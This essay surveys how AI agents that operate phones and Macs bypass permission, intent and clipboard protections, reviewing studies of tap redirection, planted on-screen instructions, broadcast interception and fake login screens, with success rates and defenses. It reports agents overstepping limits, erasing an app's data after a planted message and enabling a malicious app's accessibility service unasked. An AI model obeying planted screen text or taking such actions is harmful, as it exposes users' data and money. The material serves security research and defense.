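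Other trojans in MITRE's list, including Ginp, Riltok and TrickMo, inject input to take the role of default text-messaging app. This may also get them past the hard restriction on text-message permissions, since Android can allowlist a permission when a role requires it. TrickMo clicks through pop-ups too fast for the user to react.

In each case, Android showed its permission screen, received a press on the button that grants access, and recorded the result. The guarantee fails because the program that requested the permission also answered for the user.

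An honest agent could do something similar by accident, though the permission would go to another app. Suppose the user asks the agent to collect a daily reward in the game, and the game requests access to contacts, opening a dialog that covers the reward button. An agent built to finish tasks might treat the dialog as an obstacle and press "Allow". The game could then read the whole address book, and it would keep that access after the agent finished. The game can carry out this attack without a fake dialog or hidden instructions, simply by requesting access while the agent is operating the phone.

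### The Cloak and Dagger study

*Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would notice an app taking over their phone. The test app used two permissions, one to draw over other apps and one to act as an accessibility service. At the time, Android automatically granted the first to apps from the Play Store. Users had to turn on the second themselves, but the app disguised the screens involved so that they did so without knowing.

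The researchers recruited 20 people at their own institution, including doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and administrative staff. All had some familiarity with Android. As a cover story, the researchers said they had invented a security mechanism and wanted to know whether it had noticeable effects. In the first part, each participant tapped three buttons in what looked like a tutorial and then watched a video of about 20 seconds. In the second, they logged in to Facebook with test credentials. Participants did each part twice, with and without the attack, in random order.

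In the attack run of the tutorial, the three taps turned on the accessibility service. While the video played, the app installed a second app and gave it every permission and device administrator rights. In the attack run of the login, the app captured the Facebook password.

None of the 20 participants suspected an attack. In the login test, 18 noticed no difference between the two runs, and the other two saw graphical glitches but didn't realize what caused them. Even after the researchers told everyone that the app was malicious and let them explore the phone, nobody worked out what had happened. One participant found the second app, named "Google Parental Control", and assumed that it was part of the system.

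The sample was small and came from one institution, and the participants used a phone the researchers supplied. But the setup made detection easier than it would be in real life, because the participants expected to find some effect and could compare the attack with a clean run. Some even reported differences in the video that were unrelated to the attack.

Fratantonio and colleagues tested only Android 6.0.1, so their results don't show which buttons a current phone protects. Their finding about users is more likely to still hold, because users can't object to a permission grant they don't see. An agent can also work unseen without covering the screen, for example when the user has put the phone down.

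### What Android protects now

Android marked any touch that had passed through another app's window, and its permission switches could reject marked touches. But Fratantonio and colleagues found that Android didn't mark clicks made by an accessibility service, so the switches accepted them even when a picture covered the whole screen. *Backport overlay security fix* (Weaver, 2017) records Google's response to part of this problem, a change that removes other apps' overlays from permission screens and from the screen for approving an accessibility service. A related change, Weaver's *Migrate to new overlay-preventing flag*, came with a test in which an accessibility service tries to cover the permission dialog.

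These fixes keep the dialog visible, which helps a person who might otherwise press a button without seeing what it does, but they don't stop software from pressing the button.

The guarantee holds for agents that use Computer Control, because they can't answer permission prompts. In the source code that utzcoz read, Computer Control always blocks PermissionController from opening on the virtual display, under both the strict policy and the older one. If the airline app asks for location during a session, no dialog appears for the agent to press, so it has to continue without the location or hand the app over to the user. The older policy may leave a gap, because the agent could still open the Settings app, which has the switch that turns on accessibility services.

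The closest thing to a block on accessibility services is accessibilityDataSensitive, a setting that hides part of an app's interface from any service without the accessibility-tool label and stops that service from acting on it. The Android Developers Blog (2025) presents it as a new defense in Android 16 against malware that reads the screen and injects touches, although Guardsquare lists it as available from Android 14. In 2017, Fratantonio and colleagues proposed a similar flag that would have stopped accessibility services from pressing sensitive buttons, with an exception only for software signed with the system's key. Android instead exempts every service with the accessibility-tool label, so independent screen readers keep working.

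An ordinary accessibility service's ability to press "Allow" on a current phone therefore depends on its label. A labeled service almost certainly can, because a blind person must be able to answer the dialog through a screen reader. Malware from outside Google Play can claim the label too. For an unlabeled service, it depends on whether Google has applied accessibilityDataSensitive to the dialog's buttons, which is unclear. MITRE last updated its page in May 2026, but its entries for the trojans BRATA and Cerberus don't list the Android versions they worked on.

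Two other defenses work earlier, by keeping an accessibility service from starting. One is Android 17's Advanced Protection, if the owner has switched it on. The other is Restricted Settings, which since Android 13 has blocked users from turning on accessibility access for some apps from outside Google Play. *The Accessibility Abyss* (Apvrille, 2024) notes that the restriction doesn't apply to apps from any store that uses a certain kind of installer, that malware can imitate such a store, and that a user can lift the restriction if the malware asks them to.

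An agent that works over ADB doesn't use an accessibility service, so these accessibility rules don't apply to its taps. Preinstalled assistants must request runtime permissions like other apps, apart from limited exceptions for default apps such as the dialer. But if an assistant can inject taps through INJECT_EVENTS, the manufacturer has to make sure the assistant doesn't answer its own permission requests.

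### Using a permission that another app has

Even if Google closed all these gaps, so that only a person could press "Allow", an agent without the location permission could still open a map app and read the phone's location. It could also get a friend's number from the contacts app or send a text from the messaging app. No dialog would appear, because the user has already granted those apps the permissions they need.

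The location service worked correctly. It gave the location to the map app, which had requested it and had permission to receive it. The agent made no request but got the location by reading the screen, so the runtime permission did not keep the location from an app that the user never allowed to have it.

An agent that reads the map learns only what the map shows when it looks. Holding the location permission would still give the agent more, because an app with background access can track the phone's location all day without opening a window.

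However, Android's distinction between foreground and background access protects users less when an agent can open apps. The system treats an app as using location in the foreground whenever one of its screens is visible. That rule made sense when a visible screen usually meant that a person had opened the app. An agent can open a map app itself, and the app may then use its "while in use" location permission. Opening an app might also keep Android from revoking its permissions for disuse, even if the phone's owner has forgotten about the app.

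### Permission re-delegation

*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) named a closely related problem before phone agents existed. Permission re-delegation occurs when an app that has a permission performs a privileged task for an app that doesn't, without the user's involvement. It is a special case of the confused deputy, in which the deputy's authority comes from a permission that the user granted. For example, an app that can't send text messages gets another app to send one.

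The researchers examined 872 Android apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it requested permissions and also had a component that any other app could call in the background. By this measure, 320 apps, or 37%, were at risk. Not all 320 were necessarily vulnerable, since a component that any app can call may do nothing dangerous.

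The researchers then looked for working attacks on the core apps and found 15 vulnerabilities in five of them. Every attack ran without any sign on the screen. In the Settings app, for example, pressing the Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS button sent a message to another part of the app, which made the change. That part accepted the same message from any app, so an app with no permissions could switch all three on and off. Google confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities.

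Their proposed defense, IPC Inspection, works on messages between apps (IPC stands for inter-process communication). When one app sends a message to another, the operating system reduces the recipient's permissions to those that both apps have. If *P*(*R*) is the set of permissions held by the requester and *P*(*D*) is the deputy's set, then after the message the deputy has only

*P*(*D*) ∩ *P*(*R*).

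The requester keeps its own permissions. If a message passes through several apps, the last one is left with only the permissions they all share, so an attacker gains nothing by adding a go-between.

The user might be using the deputy when such a message arrives. To avoid disrupting them, the system normally starts a second copy of the deputy with reduced permissions, and the copy on screen keeps its full set. The researchers' Android prototype stopped all the attacks they had built.

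The drawback of IPC Inspection is that some apps need permissions they would never use themselves. For instance, the app Beer Cloud used a separate barcode scanner to read labels, so it would have needed the camera permission too, even though only the scanner used the camera.

### When the request is a tap

IPC Inspection wouldn't detect a screen-operating agent, because the agent injects a tap instead of sending the map app a message. The system delivers that tap as it would deliver one from a finger. Felt and colleagues exempted messages from the system. They also exempted the launcher (the home screen), because otherwise opening an app from its icon could have removed that app's permissions. The agent uses the copy of the app meant for the user, which keeps all its permissions.

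Google could change this, since Android can often identify a tap's source. Computer Control sends its input through virtual devices, and even in 2017 the system handled accessibility clicks differently from real touches. Android could therefore label each injected tap with the agent's identity and apply the same rule, so that the map app would have only the permissions that the agent also has.

Under a rule that limits an app to the permissions it shares with the agent operating it, an agent with no permissions would be useless for most of what people want from it. The map couldn't find the phone, and the messaging app couldn't send a text. The user would then have to grant the agent location, contacts, text messages and so on. Once the agent held every permission that the map app has, the rule would no longer restrict the map app. Felt and colleagues worried about a mild version of this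 problem in apps like Beer Cloud. It is worse for a general-purpose agent, which might need to operate almost any app on the phone.

They also suggested a softer version for systems that ask for permission at the time of use. When the operating system detects re-delegation, it could ask the user whether to allow both apps to carry out the action, such as sending a text message. This could work for an agent if the system blocked the agent from answering the prompt. The user would get a lot of prompts, but each would concern a specific action by a specific pair of apps.

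Even that version would protect actions better than data. Felt and colleagues classified 142 Android functions that require a permission and found that 84 perform actions and 58 return data. With labeled taps, the system could refuse to send a text on the agent's behalf. But a contacts app may have loaded its list before the agent started, and the agent then needs only a screenshot to read it. The 2011 defense deliberately excludes this case, because it doesn't try to stop an app from sharing data that it obtained properly and for its own purposes.

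The researchers also chose not to defend against a case that has since become important, in which an app with permissions asks an app without them for information, and the reply may lead it to do something harmful. Reducing an app's permissions after every reply would have broken ordinary apps, and the researchers expected such attacks to be uncommon. An agent that reads the game's screen is always in this position, because it has far more power than the game and the text in the game's window acts as the reply.

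### Why blocking the dialog isn't enough

Blocking the agent works well for permission dialogs because Android draws them all with one component and an agent rarely needs to press the button itself. It can hand the question to the user, which takes a few seconds.

Neither condition applies to a map or a contact list. Thousands of apps display data that they obtained through a permission, so there is no single component to block. The agent also often needs that data for its task, such as a pickup point to book a ride.

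A user who lets an agent operate an app therefore also lends it that app's permissions, as far as the app's interface allows. Felt and colleagues wanted two cooperating apps to have only the permissions they share, but an agent gets something closer to all the permissions the apps have between them. If the chat app can use contacts and the microphone, and the airline app can use location, an agent that operates both can use all three without holding any of those permissions itself. Limiting the agent to named apps, as Computer Control's strict policy does, reduces the number of permissions it can borrow, but the agent can still use whatever those apps offer.

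An agent can take data from one app and give it to another app that the user has refused. Suppose the user denied a game access to location, and the game then offers a bonus for entering a street address in a text box. An agent that has just booked a ride may know the address and type it in. The game's location permission stays off, and PermissionController shows no dialog because the game receives the address as typed text. Unlike someone who types in the address themselves, the user may not know that the game has it.

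## Messages between apps

Apps on a phone can send each other requests through the operating system. Android and iOS both let the receiving app limit which requests it accepts, and Android often lets it check which app sent a request. An agent's taps don't go through these controls. The agent also opens a new route between apps, because text that one app displays can lead the agent to act in another.

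### Intents on Android

Android apps communicate through intents, which are requests for a component of an app, such as a screen or a background service, to do something. An explicit intent names the component, while an implicit intent only describes a job, such as sharing a photo, and Android finds apps that can do it. According to OWASP's *MASTG KNOW 0137*, part of a guide to testing app security, Android compares the intent's action, category and data with the filters that apps have declared.

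The receiving app's developer chooses which components other apps can start by exporting them. Android blocks other apps from starting the rest. The airline app's developer might export the screen that opens a booking from a link, but not the screen that charges a saved card. Android Developers' *Android intent and component security best practices* tells developers not to export any component that doesn't need to communicate with other apps.

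An exported component can still require the sender to hold a permission. This excludes almost no apps if the permission is "normal", the term Android Developers' *Permission-based access control to exported components* uses for low-risk permissions that apps get automatically. A signature permission is much stricter, because Android gives it only to apps signed with the same developer's key.

A service can also check its caller's identity. It asks Android for the caller's user ID, looks up which app has that ID, and compares the app's signing certificate with the one it expects. The service should repeat this check on every call, because Android caches the connection and may not rerun a check made only when the caller first connected.

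This method doesn't work for broadcasts, which are messages that several apps can receive at once. When a broadcast receiver looks up the sender's user ID, it gets its own app's ID instead. Developers have to protect broadcasts in other ways, for example with a signature permission.

An app can also undo its own protection if it receives an intent that contains a second intent and launches the second one without checking it. The sender can then reach a private screen that it couldn't have opened directly, which makes the receiving app a confused deputy. Android Developers advises checking the second intent against a list of allowed destinations before launching it.

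### Share sheets, extensions and URL schemes on iPhones

iPhone users can send a photo or a link to another app through the share sheet, a menu that iOS displays. Many apps in that menu receive the item through a share extension, a small program that comes with the app but runs in a separate process. The extension gets the item that the user shared, but no access to the sending app's files.

URL schemes let one app open another through a link. For example, if the airline app registered the prefix "airline:", other apps could open it with links that start that way. iOS doesn't check who owns a prefix, so a different developer can register the same one. iOS also identifies the sending app only when both apps come from the same developer. Universal links deal with the ownership problem by using ordinary web addresses, which an app can claim only if the website lists it.

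### AppFunctions

Google has built a similar channel for AI assistants. According to Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, apps can declare functions for assistants to call, such as searching emails or creating a task. Android 16 and later keep an index of these functions. To find or call another app's functions, an assistant needs a privileged permission that Android grants only to authorized system assistants. Gemini can use AppFunctions through a developer preview. Until a developer publishes an app's connection to Gemini, it works only for testers on that developer's list.

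utzcoz traced what happens to a call in Android's source code. The system first confirms that the caller is the app it claims to be. It then checks the employer's policy, if there is one, and whether the assistant has access to this particular app. It also checks whether the function is switched on. Only then does it contact the receiving app, which learns the assistant's package name and signing details and can refuse the request itself.

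Each grant covers one assistant and one app, so a user could let Gemini use the airline app but not the bank app. A user's refusal overrides an administrator's approval. However, manufacturers can approve pairs in advance, and the user may never be asked about those. The code for these grants is behind a feature flag, so some phones that support AppFunctions may not use it.

Android logs each call, including which assistant called which app, when, and for how long. It can also record whether the call answered a user's request or ran on a schedule. The log goes back seven days. This is much more information than an app gets from a tap, but it still doesn't show how data moved between apps. In one of Google's examples, an assistant finds a noodle recipe in an email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. The log can group the two calls as part of one task, but it has no field to record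 that the ingredients came from the email.

### Taps have no addressee

A tap specifies only a position on the screen. *Zero-Permission Manipulation* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that Android delivers the tap to whatever component is at that position when the tap arrives. The agent can't specify which app should receive it.

Accessibility services partly solve this, since they can act on a specific element instead of a position. But two of the six agents that Qian and colleagues tested, Droidrun and AppAgent, choose an element from the accessibility tree and then still tap the coordinates of its center.

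The agent's taps can also open screens that the developer never exported. When the agent taps "Pay" in the airline app, the app's own code opens the private payment screen. Android allows this because the intent comes from the airline app itself, and a caller check would succeed for the same reason. The agent can therefore use the payment screen without breaking the rule that no other app may send it an intent.

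The agent still has to follow the app's normal path to that screen, including any confirmation step that a program able to send intents to private components might skip.

The airline app also can't identify the source of typed text. If the chat app had sent the booking code in an intent, the airline app could at least identify it as external data, which Google advises developers to validate. When an agent types the code, it looks like the user's own input. This matters little for a booking code, but more for a bank account number that the agent copied from a stranger's message.

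An app can sometimes guess that an agent is operating it. Qian and colleagues describe perfectly straight swipes, regular timing and a completely still phone as signals that a malicious app could use to decide when to attack. A bank's app could look for the same signals. Neither app would learn which agent was operating it or where the agent got its data.

### The gap between looking and acting

An agent reads the screen, waits for its model's answer, and then taps. If another app comes to the front during the wait, the tap lands in that app instead. This can happen by accident, for instance when a phone call comes in just before the agent presses "Send".

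Qian and colleagues showed that an app can deliberately change what is on the screen before the agent taps. Suppose the user asks the agent to collect a daily reward in a game. While the agent is deciding to tap the "Collect" button, the game opens a shopping app that has a purchase button in the same place. The agent then buys something that neither it nor the user meant to buy. The game needs no dangerous permissions, because any app on the screen may open another with an ordinary intent.

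The researchers tested six open-source agents, mostly with the model Qwen3-VL-Plus. In the five they timed, the average wait between screenshot and tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Redirecting a single tap worked every time. They also tried 15 complete tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app and buying something online. Some tasks needed several redirected taps. Two agents carried out all 15, and the least vulnerable, AppAgent, carried out 10.

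Much of AppAgent's resistance was accidental. Some attacks used a notification to bring the agent back to the malicious app between taps, but AppAgent chooses what to tap from the foreground app's accessibility tree, which doesn't include notifications.

Confirmation dialogs helped, but not reliably. When the malicious app's screen had nothing to do with the dialog, the agents approved a file deletion in one of 60 trials. When the app had first given a plausible reason to delete files, they approved it in 34 of 60, ranging from three of ten trials for two agents to all ten for AutoGLM.

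When the malicious app opened the accessibility settings, the agents often went beyond what the attack required and turned on the app's accessibility service, reasoning that the app needed it to work. This could let an app that started with no special access read and operate other apps by itself.

Faster models will shorten the wait, but probably not enough to solve the problem. In a separate attack by Zhang and colleagues, a fake login screen appeared within 50 milliseconds of the real app opening. Even an agent that decided in one second would leave plenty of time for such a switch.

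Telling the agent to stay in certain apps can make things worse. Qian and colleagues found that agents told to do this treated the unexpected app as an error and went straight back to the malicious one, which could then redirect the next tap. A restriction in the operating system should work better. The strict policy that utzcoz found in Computer Control would stop the game from opening a shopping app on the virtual display, unless the shopping app was also a target app.

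### Text that leads the agent into another app

Misleading text on the screen can also change what the agent does. If text in the game leads the agent to open the bank app, the game has in effect sent the bank app a message without an intent, an exported component or a permission check.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this in *Hijacking JARVIS*. They gave seven agents 58 tasks in eight Android apps and changed parts of the screen that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of a post. Misleading text written by people made the agents take the attacker's chosen action 28.8% of the time on average. Text that a program assembled from a simple template was almost as effective, at 24.8%.

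Most of these actions didn't cross from one app to another. Instructions to stop worked on the agents most often (43.1% of the time), followed by instructions to tap something (34.9%). Instructions to navigate elsewhere, such as to the home screen, worked only 8.5% of the time, partly because the agents often tapped the misleading text instead.

A false message in one app can cause damage elsewhere. In one case, an agent was supposed to delete a single recipe. After reading a planted message that the task was impossible, the agent concluded that the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and erased all of the app's data.

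The July 2025 study used models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. In a related test on still screenshots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest to mislead. All the models that could use images were easier to mislead with screenshots than with text descriptions of the same screens.

*Not an A11y* directly tested whether text planted in one app could make an agent act in another. In most trials, the text told the agent to leave its task, open Android's Settings app, find the phone's build number and report it. The number is harmless, but to get it the agent must do something in another app that the user never requested. An attack counted as successful only if the agent revealed the number.

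The researchers ran 420 trials on physical phones with two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, and two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. Averaged across the types of attack, the success rates were:

| Framework | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 82.2% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use | 75.0% | 15.0% |

Results varied widely with the combination of framework and model. With Qwen, Mobile-Use never revealed the number in six of the eight types of attack, including text in notifications, notes and contacts. It still took steps toward the attacker's goal in some of those trials, including two of the five with text in a calendar event. The other two types were text in a web page, which succeeded in four of five trials, and text hidden in the accessibility tree, which succeeded in two of five. Each setup had only five trials, so the individual figures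 are rough.

Giving the agent screenshots as well as the accessibility tree had mixed results, although screenshots could help it notice text that isn't visible on the screen. In MobileRun's planning mode, they reduced Gemma's average from 89% to 62%, but in the faster mode they raised it from 85% to 90%.

*MobileWorldSafety* tested stronger models on a wider range of harms. It has 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps, with the planted text in places like emails, web pages, social posts and stored files. A program checks the phone afterward, for example to see whether the agent sent an email to the attacker's address. An AI model judges unclear cases, and its verdicts matched people's on 92.1% of the 76 cases the researchers compared.

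The benchmark leaves out tasks in which the agent never reached the planted text, because the agent can't take credit for resisting something it didn't see. This makes a big difference for weaker agents. Calculating the rates over all 142 tasks as well gives:

| Model | Tasks where it reached the text | Misled, of those | Misled, of all 142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 66.9% | 61.3% |
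| Qwen3.5 397B | 124 | 51.6% | 45.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 32B | 106 | 44.3% | 33.1% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 89 | 40.4% | 25.4% |

These figures include cases where the agent only partly carried out the attack. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17 of the 57 successful attacks were partial.

Gemini 3 Pro reached the planted text most often and was also the most likely to follow it, so greater ability didn't make it safer here. Reasoning before acting didn't help either, as Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 57.9% of the time with reasoning and 51.2% without. Most of the difference came from attacks that the version with reasoning partly carried out and the version without reasoning abandoned.

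None of these studies tested the frontier models of late 2026, which may do better. The rates also can't show a trend between 2025 and 2026, because the studies used different tasks and definitions of success. A fair comparison would require running old and new models on the same benchmark.

### Weaknesses in the agents' own channels

Agents also pass information between their own parts, and some do it in ways that Android's guidance warns against. Zhang and colleagues tried seven attacks on five open-source frameworks (AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA), and each framework was vulnerable to at least six.

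One attack intercepts the text that an agent types. Open-AutoGLM sends its text to a keyboard app in a broadcast with no permission check, so any app that listens for the broadcast also receives the text, without needing any permissions. The user would see nothing unusual. MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 use the same kind of broadcast for some characters, including those outside the basic Latin alphabet. The attack captured the text in all 20 trials on each of these three agents. AppAgent and AppAgentX were immune because they type through ADB's own text command.

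In the booking example, the game could read the booking code this way as the agent typed it. The leak would come entirely from the agent, since the chat and airline apps would give the game nothing and would both have followed Android's rules.

Four of the five frameworks also save their screenshots in shared storage, where the malicious app could change them. It had 50 to 500 milliseconds, about 210 on average, to change each image before the computer collected it. The attack succeeded in at least 19 of 20 trials on each of the four. The fifth, MobA, sends its screenshots straight to the computer, so there was no file to change.

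That test counted an attack as successful if the model read the planted text or recognized a planted image, whether or not it would have acted on it. The same criterion applied to two attacks that hid text from the user by making it too faint to see or placing it behind the display's rounded corners. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level tested. These results show that a message can reach the model without the user noticing. Finding out how often agents act on such messages requires studies like *Not an A11y*.

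The fake login screen was a more complete attack. All five agents entered the user's credentials in all 20 trials, since nothing on the screen identified the app that had drawn it. But the malicious app needed accessibility access to know when to appear, and an app with that access could have stolen typed text in other ways.

### Defenses and what they leave open

Agent developers can fix the leaks in their own channels fairly easily. Zhang and colleagues recommend sending screenshots directly to the computer, as MobA does. For typed text, they recommend either addressing the broadcast to one named component or protecting it with a signature permission. An agent could then type the booking code without the game intercepting it.

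The gap before a tap is harder to close. Qian and colleagues don't propose a defense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents compare the app in front before and after each action, and keep a list of apps they expect to use. Checking afterward is too late if the tap has already bought something. Checking just before the tap would reduce the gap from seconds to a fraction of a second, but another app could still come to the front in that time. Android could close the gap by letting an agent specify the intended app with each tap, and discarding the tap if a different app is in front.

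Even that wouldn't help if text on the screen had already misled the agent, because the agent would then deliberately name the wrong app. The simplest defense against misleading text is to warn the agent in its instructions. In *MobileWorldSafety*, telling the model to distrust content from its surroundings reduced the attack success rate from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5, and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. But both models also gave up more often. Qwen3.5 resisted the attack without finishing the user's task in 20 cases, up from two.

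*Not an A11y* recommends recording where each piece of text came from and treating the text as information, never as an instruction. The researchers haven't tested this yet. Android can supply part of the record, since the accessibility tree shows which app an element belongs to. But a stranger's message and the chat app's own buttons both belong to the chat app, so the agent could tell them apart only if the app's developer marked which text comes from other people.

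The researchers also suggest checking every move to another app against the user's request. This check would catch an agent that opens Settings while summarizing a shopping list. In the booking example, though, the user wants the agent to go from the chat app to the airline app. If a stranger's message contains a different booking code, the agent could enter that code and still pass the check.

For actions such as payments, the agent can ask the user to confirm. Zhang and colleagues warn that this often depends on the model recognizing that an action is sensitive, a judgment that a misleading screen can distort. They recommend deciding whether to ask based on what the action does. An airline app could enforce this by requiring a fingerprint before every payment, however the agent classified the action.

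AppFunctions would remove some of these problems. Each call names its recipient, so a change on the screen couldn't redirect it, and the receiving app can identify the assistant making the call. But the results can still contain text written by a stranger, as when an assistant searches the user's email. In *MobileWorldSafety*, text planted in the results of software tools misled each of the six models less often than text planted anywhere else. That is some reason to prefer structured calls to screenshots, although the assistant still has to decide what to do with the text it receives.

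## The clipboard

Copied text, such as a booking code, goes to a clipboard that all apps on the device share. Older versions of Android let any app read the clipboard, even in the background. Phones now limit which apps can read it, and they notify the user or ask for permission. These rules still stop background reading, but they don't stop an agent from opening an app and pressing "Paste" as the user would. Macs have almost no such rules.

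### What clipboard rules prevent

People copy passwords, one-time codes and account numbers, usually to paste them once. Clipboard rules are supposed to stop other apps from reading the text in the meantime without the user knowing.

Ordinary apps also read the clipboard unprompted. *Pasteboard Privacy Preview in macOS 15.4* (2025), a blog post that collects developers' reactions to a planned Mac feature, quotes Miguel Arroz, a former Apple employee. He found that Facebook's iPhone app checked the clipboard as soon as it came to the front and offered to post any link it found there. Arroz had suggested a protection to Apple, but thought it would be very hard to get right because the operating system has no straightforward way to determine whether a paste is legitimate. Agents make this even harder, because they press the same buttons as the user.

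### Android's focus rule

Since Android 10, an app can read the clipboard only if it is the default keyboard or has focus, which roughly means that the user is working in its window. In a copy of Android's source code published by the e Foundation, the system allows the default keyboard access immediately. It checks whether other installed apps have focus and refuses access if they don't.

An app can read the clipboard as soon as it has focus, without waiting for the user to press "Paste", and the user finds out afterward, if at all. According to Android Developers' *Copy and paste*, Android 12 and later usually show the message "[app name] pasted from your clipboard". The message doesn't appear when an app reads text that it copied itself, or when it has already read data from the same source app. An app can also check what type of data is on the clipboard without triggering the message.

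Android 13 added a confirmation that previews the text when an app copies something. Developers are supposed to mark passwords and card numbers as sensitive, which hides them in the preview. Android Developers' *Secure Clipboard Handling* explains that a malicious app could otherwise capture the text in a screenshot. But the mark doesn't restrict which apps can read the clipboard. Android 13 also clears the clipboard after a while.

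Some agents, such as Z.ai's, type through their own keyboard app. If that keyboard is also the phone's default, Android's exception for keyboards lets the agent read the clipboard at any time, whichever app has focus, so the focus rule fails for that agent. Ordinary keyboards have the same access, but people install those to type with and may not realize that an agent's keyboard gets it too.

### Paste permission on iPhones

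iPhones look for evidence that the user wanted to paste. According to 9to5Mac, iOS has shown an alert since version 14 when an app tries to read the clipboard without user input. In iOS 15, Apple gave developers a "secure paste" function, which MacRumors' *iOS 15 Includes Secure Paste Feature That Hides the Clipboard From Developers* (2021) describes as hiding the copied content from an app until the user pastes it there.

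iOS 16 replaced the alert with a permission prompt. Apple's *UIPasteControl* says that an app that tries to paste by itself now needs the user's approval before it gets the contents. The prompt doesn't appear if the user has clearly chosen to paste. *UIPasteBoard's privacy change in iOS 16* lists three ways to do this: choosing "Paste" from the menu over a text field, pressing Command+V on a hardware keyboard, or tapping a paste button that the system provides. Since iOS 16.1, users can also allow or deny pasting permanently for each app.

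Until recently, every iPhone app could see, without permission, a count of clipboard changes since the owner set up the phone. This count could help apps recognize the same user. Privacy Guides' *Apple Patches App Privacy Issue, Many More Left Unaddressed for Now* (2026) reported in July that Apple had fixed this in a beta of iOS 27.

### The Mac feature that hasn't arrived

A Mac app doesn't need focus to read the clipboard, because all running apps share it. A sandboxed app can continuously read and change the clipboard without any entitlements, according to a reply in *Sandbox Permissions for Clipboard Monitoring and Modification in a macOS App*, a thread on Apple's developer forum.

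In April 2025, Apple told developers in *AppKit updates* that macOS would alert the user when an app read the clipboard, unless the user had just clicked or pressed something the system recognized as a paste command. A preview that developers could switch on also included a setting to allow access for each app, deny it, or ask every time. The alert itself had no "always allow" button. Apple told one developer this was deliberate, so that apps couldn't wear users down with repeated requests until they gave permanent access.

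The feature doesn't seem to have shipped. Developers quoted in *Pasteboard Privacy Preview in macOS 15.4* found that it was off by default in macOS 26, and in March 2026 it was still only a preview. Apple released macOS 27 on 14 September 2026 and version 27.2 on 26 October, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Golden Gate*. A reader commented on the blog post that the release notes for a beta of 27.2 deprecate the preview's switch, which no longer does anything.

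Macs on version 26 or 27 probably let any running app read the clipboard without telling the user. The missing switch is unlikely to mean that Apple has turned the feature on for everyone. Another commenter reports no prompts and no visible settings, although on a Mac with some system protections turned off. Apple's list of updates also doesn't mention the feature under June 2025 or June 2026.

Even if Apple releases the feature, it may not affect agents much. The developer Gui Rambo found that the preview moved each app's main menu into a separate system process, probably so that macOS could verify that a click on "Paste" was genuine. An agent can click "Paste" in that same menu, so to stop it, macOS would also have to distinguish its clicks from a person's.

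### Three paths for the booking code

The most obvious way for the agent to move the booking code is to copy it from the chat app and paste it into the booking field in the airline app. The airline app has focus when it reads the clipboard, so Android allows the read. On an iPhone, choosing "Paste" from the menu counts as the user's decision, provided iOS treats an injected tap like a real one. The guarantee fails here because the agent itself satisfies the check.

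An agent can also paste to find out what is on the clipboard. Suppose the user has already copied the code and lets the agent operate only the airline app. The agent can't open the chat app, but it can paste into a text box in the airline app and read the code from the next screenshot. Android checks whether the airline app may read the clipboard, but not whether the agent may. The guarantee fails here too, and the consequences can be worse. If the user had last copied a password from a password manager, the agent would have pasted that instead and could have read it, even though it had no permission to open the password manager.

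An agent may be able to read copied text without pasting it. Android 13 and later show a preview of the text on the screen, so an agent that takes a screenshot while the preview is visible can read it, unless the developer marked the text as sensitive.

On the third path, the agent doesn't use the clipboard. It reads the code in the chat app and types it into the airline app, as in the original example. No app has read the clipboard, so the clipboard guarantee technically holds, but the code has still moved from one app to the other.

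The user would see different notices on each path:

| Path | Android 13 and later | iOS 16 and later | macOS 26 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies the code and pastes it | A copy confirmation, then usually a message that the airline app pasted | Nothing, if iOS accepts the injected tap | Probably nothing |
| User copies the code; agent pastes it and reads the screen | The same, but the confirmation appears when the user copies | Nothing, if iOS accepts the injected tap | Probably nothing |
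| Agent reads the code and types it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Android's message names the airline app even when the agent did the pasting. A user who had asked for a booking would have no reason to find the message suspicious, and might not see it if they had put the phone down. The message also disappears by itself and offers no way to undo the paste.

Banning an agent from the clipboard wouldn't confine the booking code to the chat app, because the agent could still type it elsewhere. But a ban would protect text that the user copied from an app the agent can't open. To work, the ban would have to cover the Paste command as well as direct reading, since pasting the text and taking a screenshot would also reveal it.

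On phones, the guarantee against background reading still holds against other apps, except that Android exempts the default keyboard. While the agent moves the code, the game in the background can't read it on Android because the game doesn't have focus, and on an iPhone the game would need permission. Macs don't offer this guarantee.

### Clipboard access in Mac agents

An agent on a Mac needs the user's consent to control other apps (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*), but macOS doesn't ask separately about the clipboard. Some agent makers ask for clipboard permission themselves. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission to control each app. The same prompt lists clipboard access as an extra permission if Claude has requested it.

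Approval for one app doesn't limit what the clipboard might contain. OpenAI's *Computer Use* says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can view and interact with "clipboard state in the target app". Apps on a Mac share a clipboard, so the target app can paste whatever the user last copied, even from another app. The quoted phrase could suggest to users that Codex sees only text copied in the target app. A user who approves only a browser could still expose a password that they copied from a password manager.

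### What the agent leaves behind

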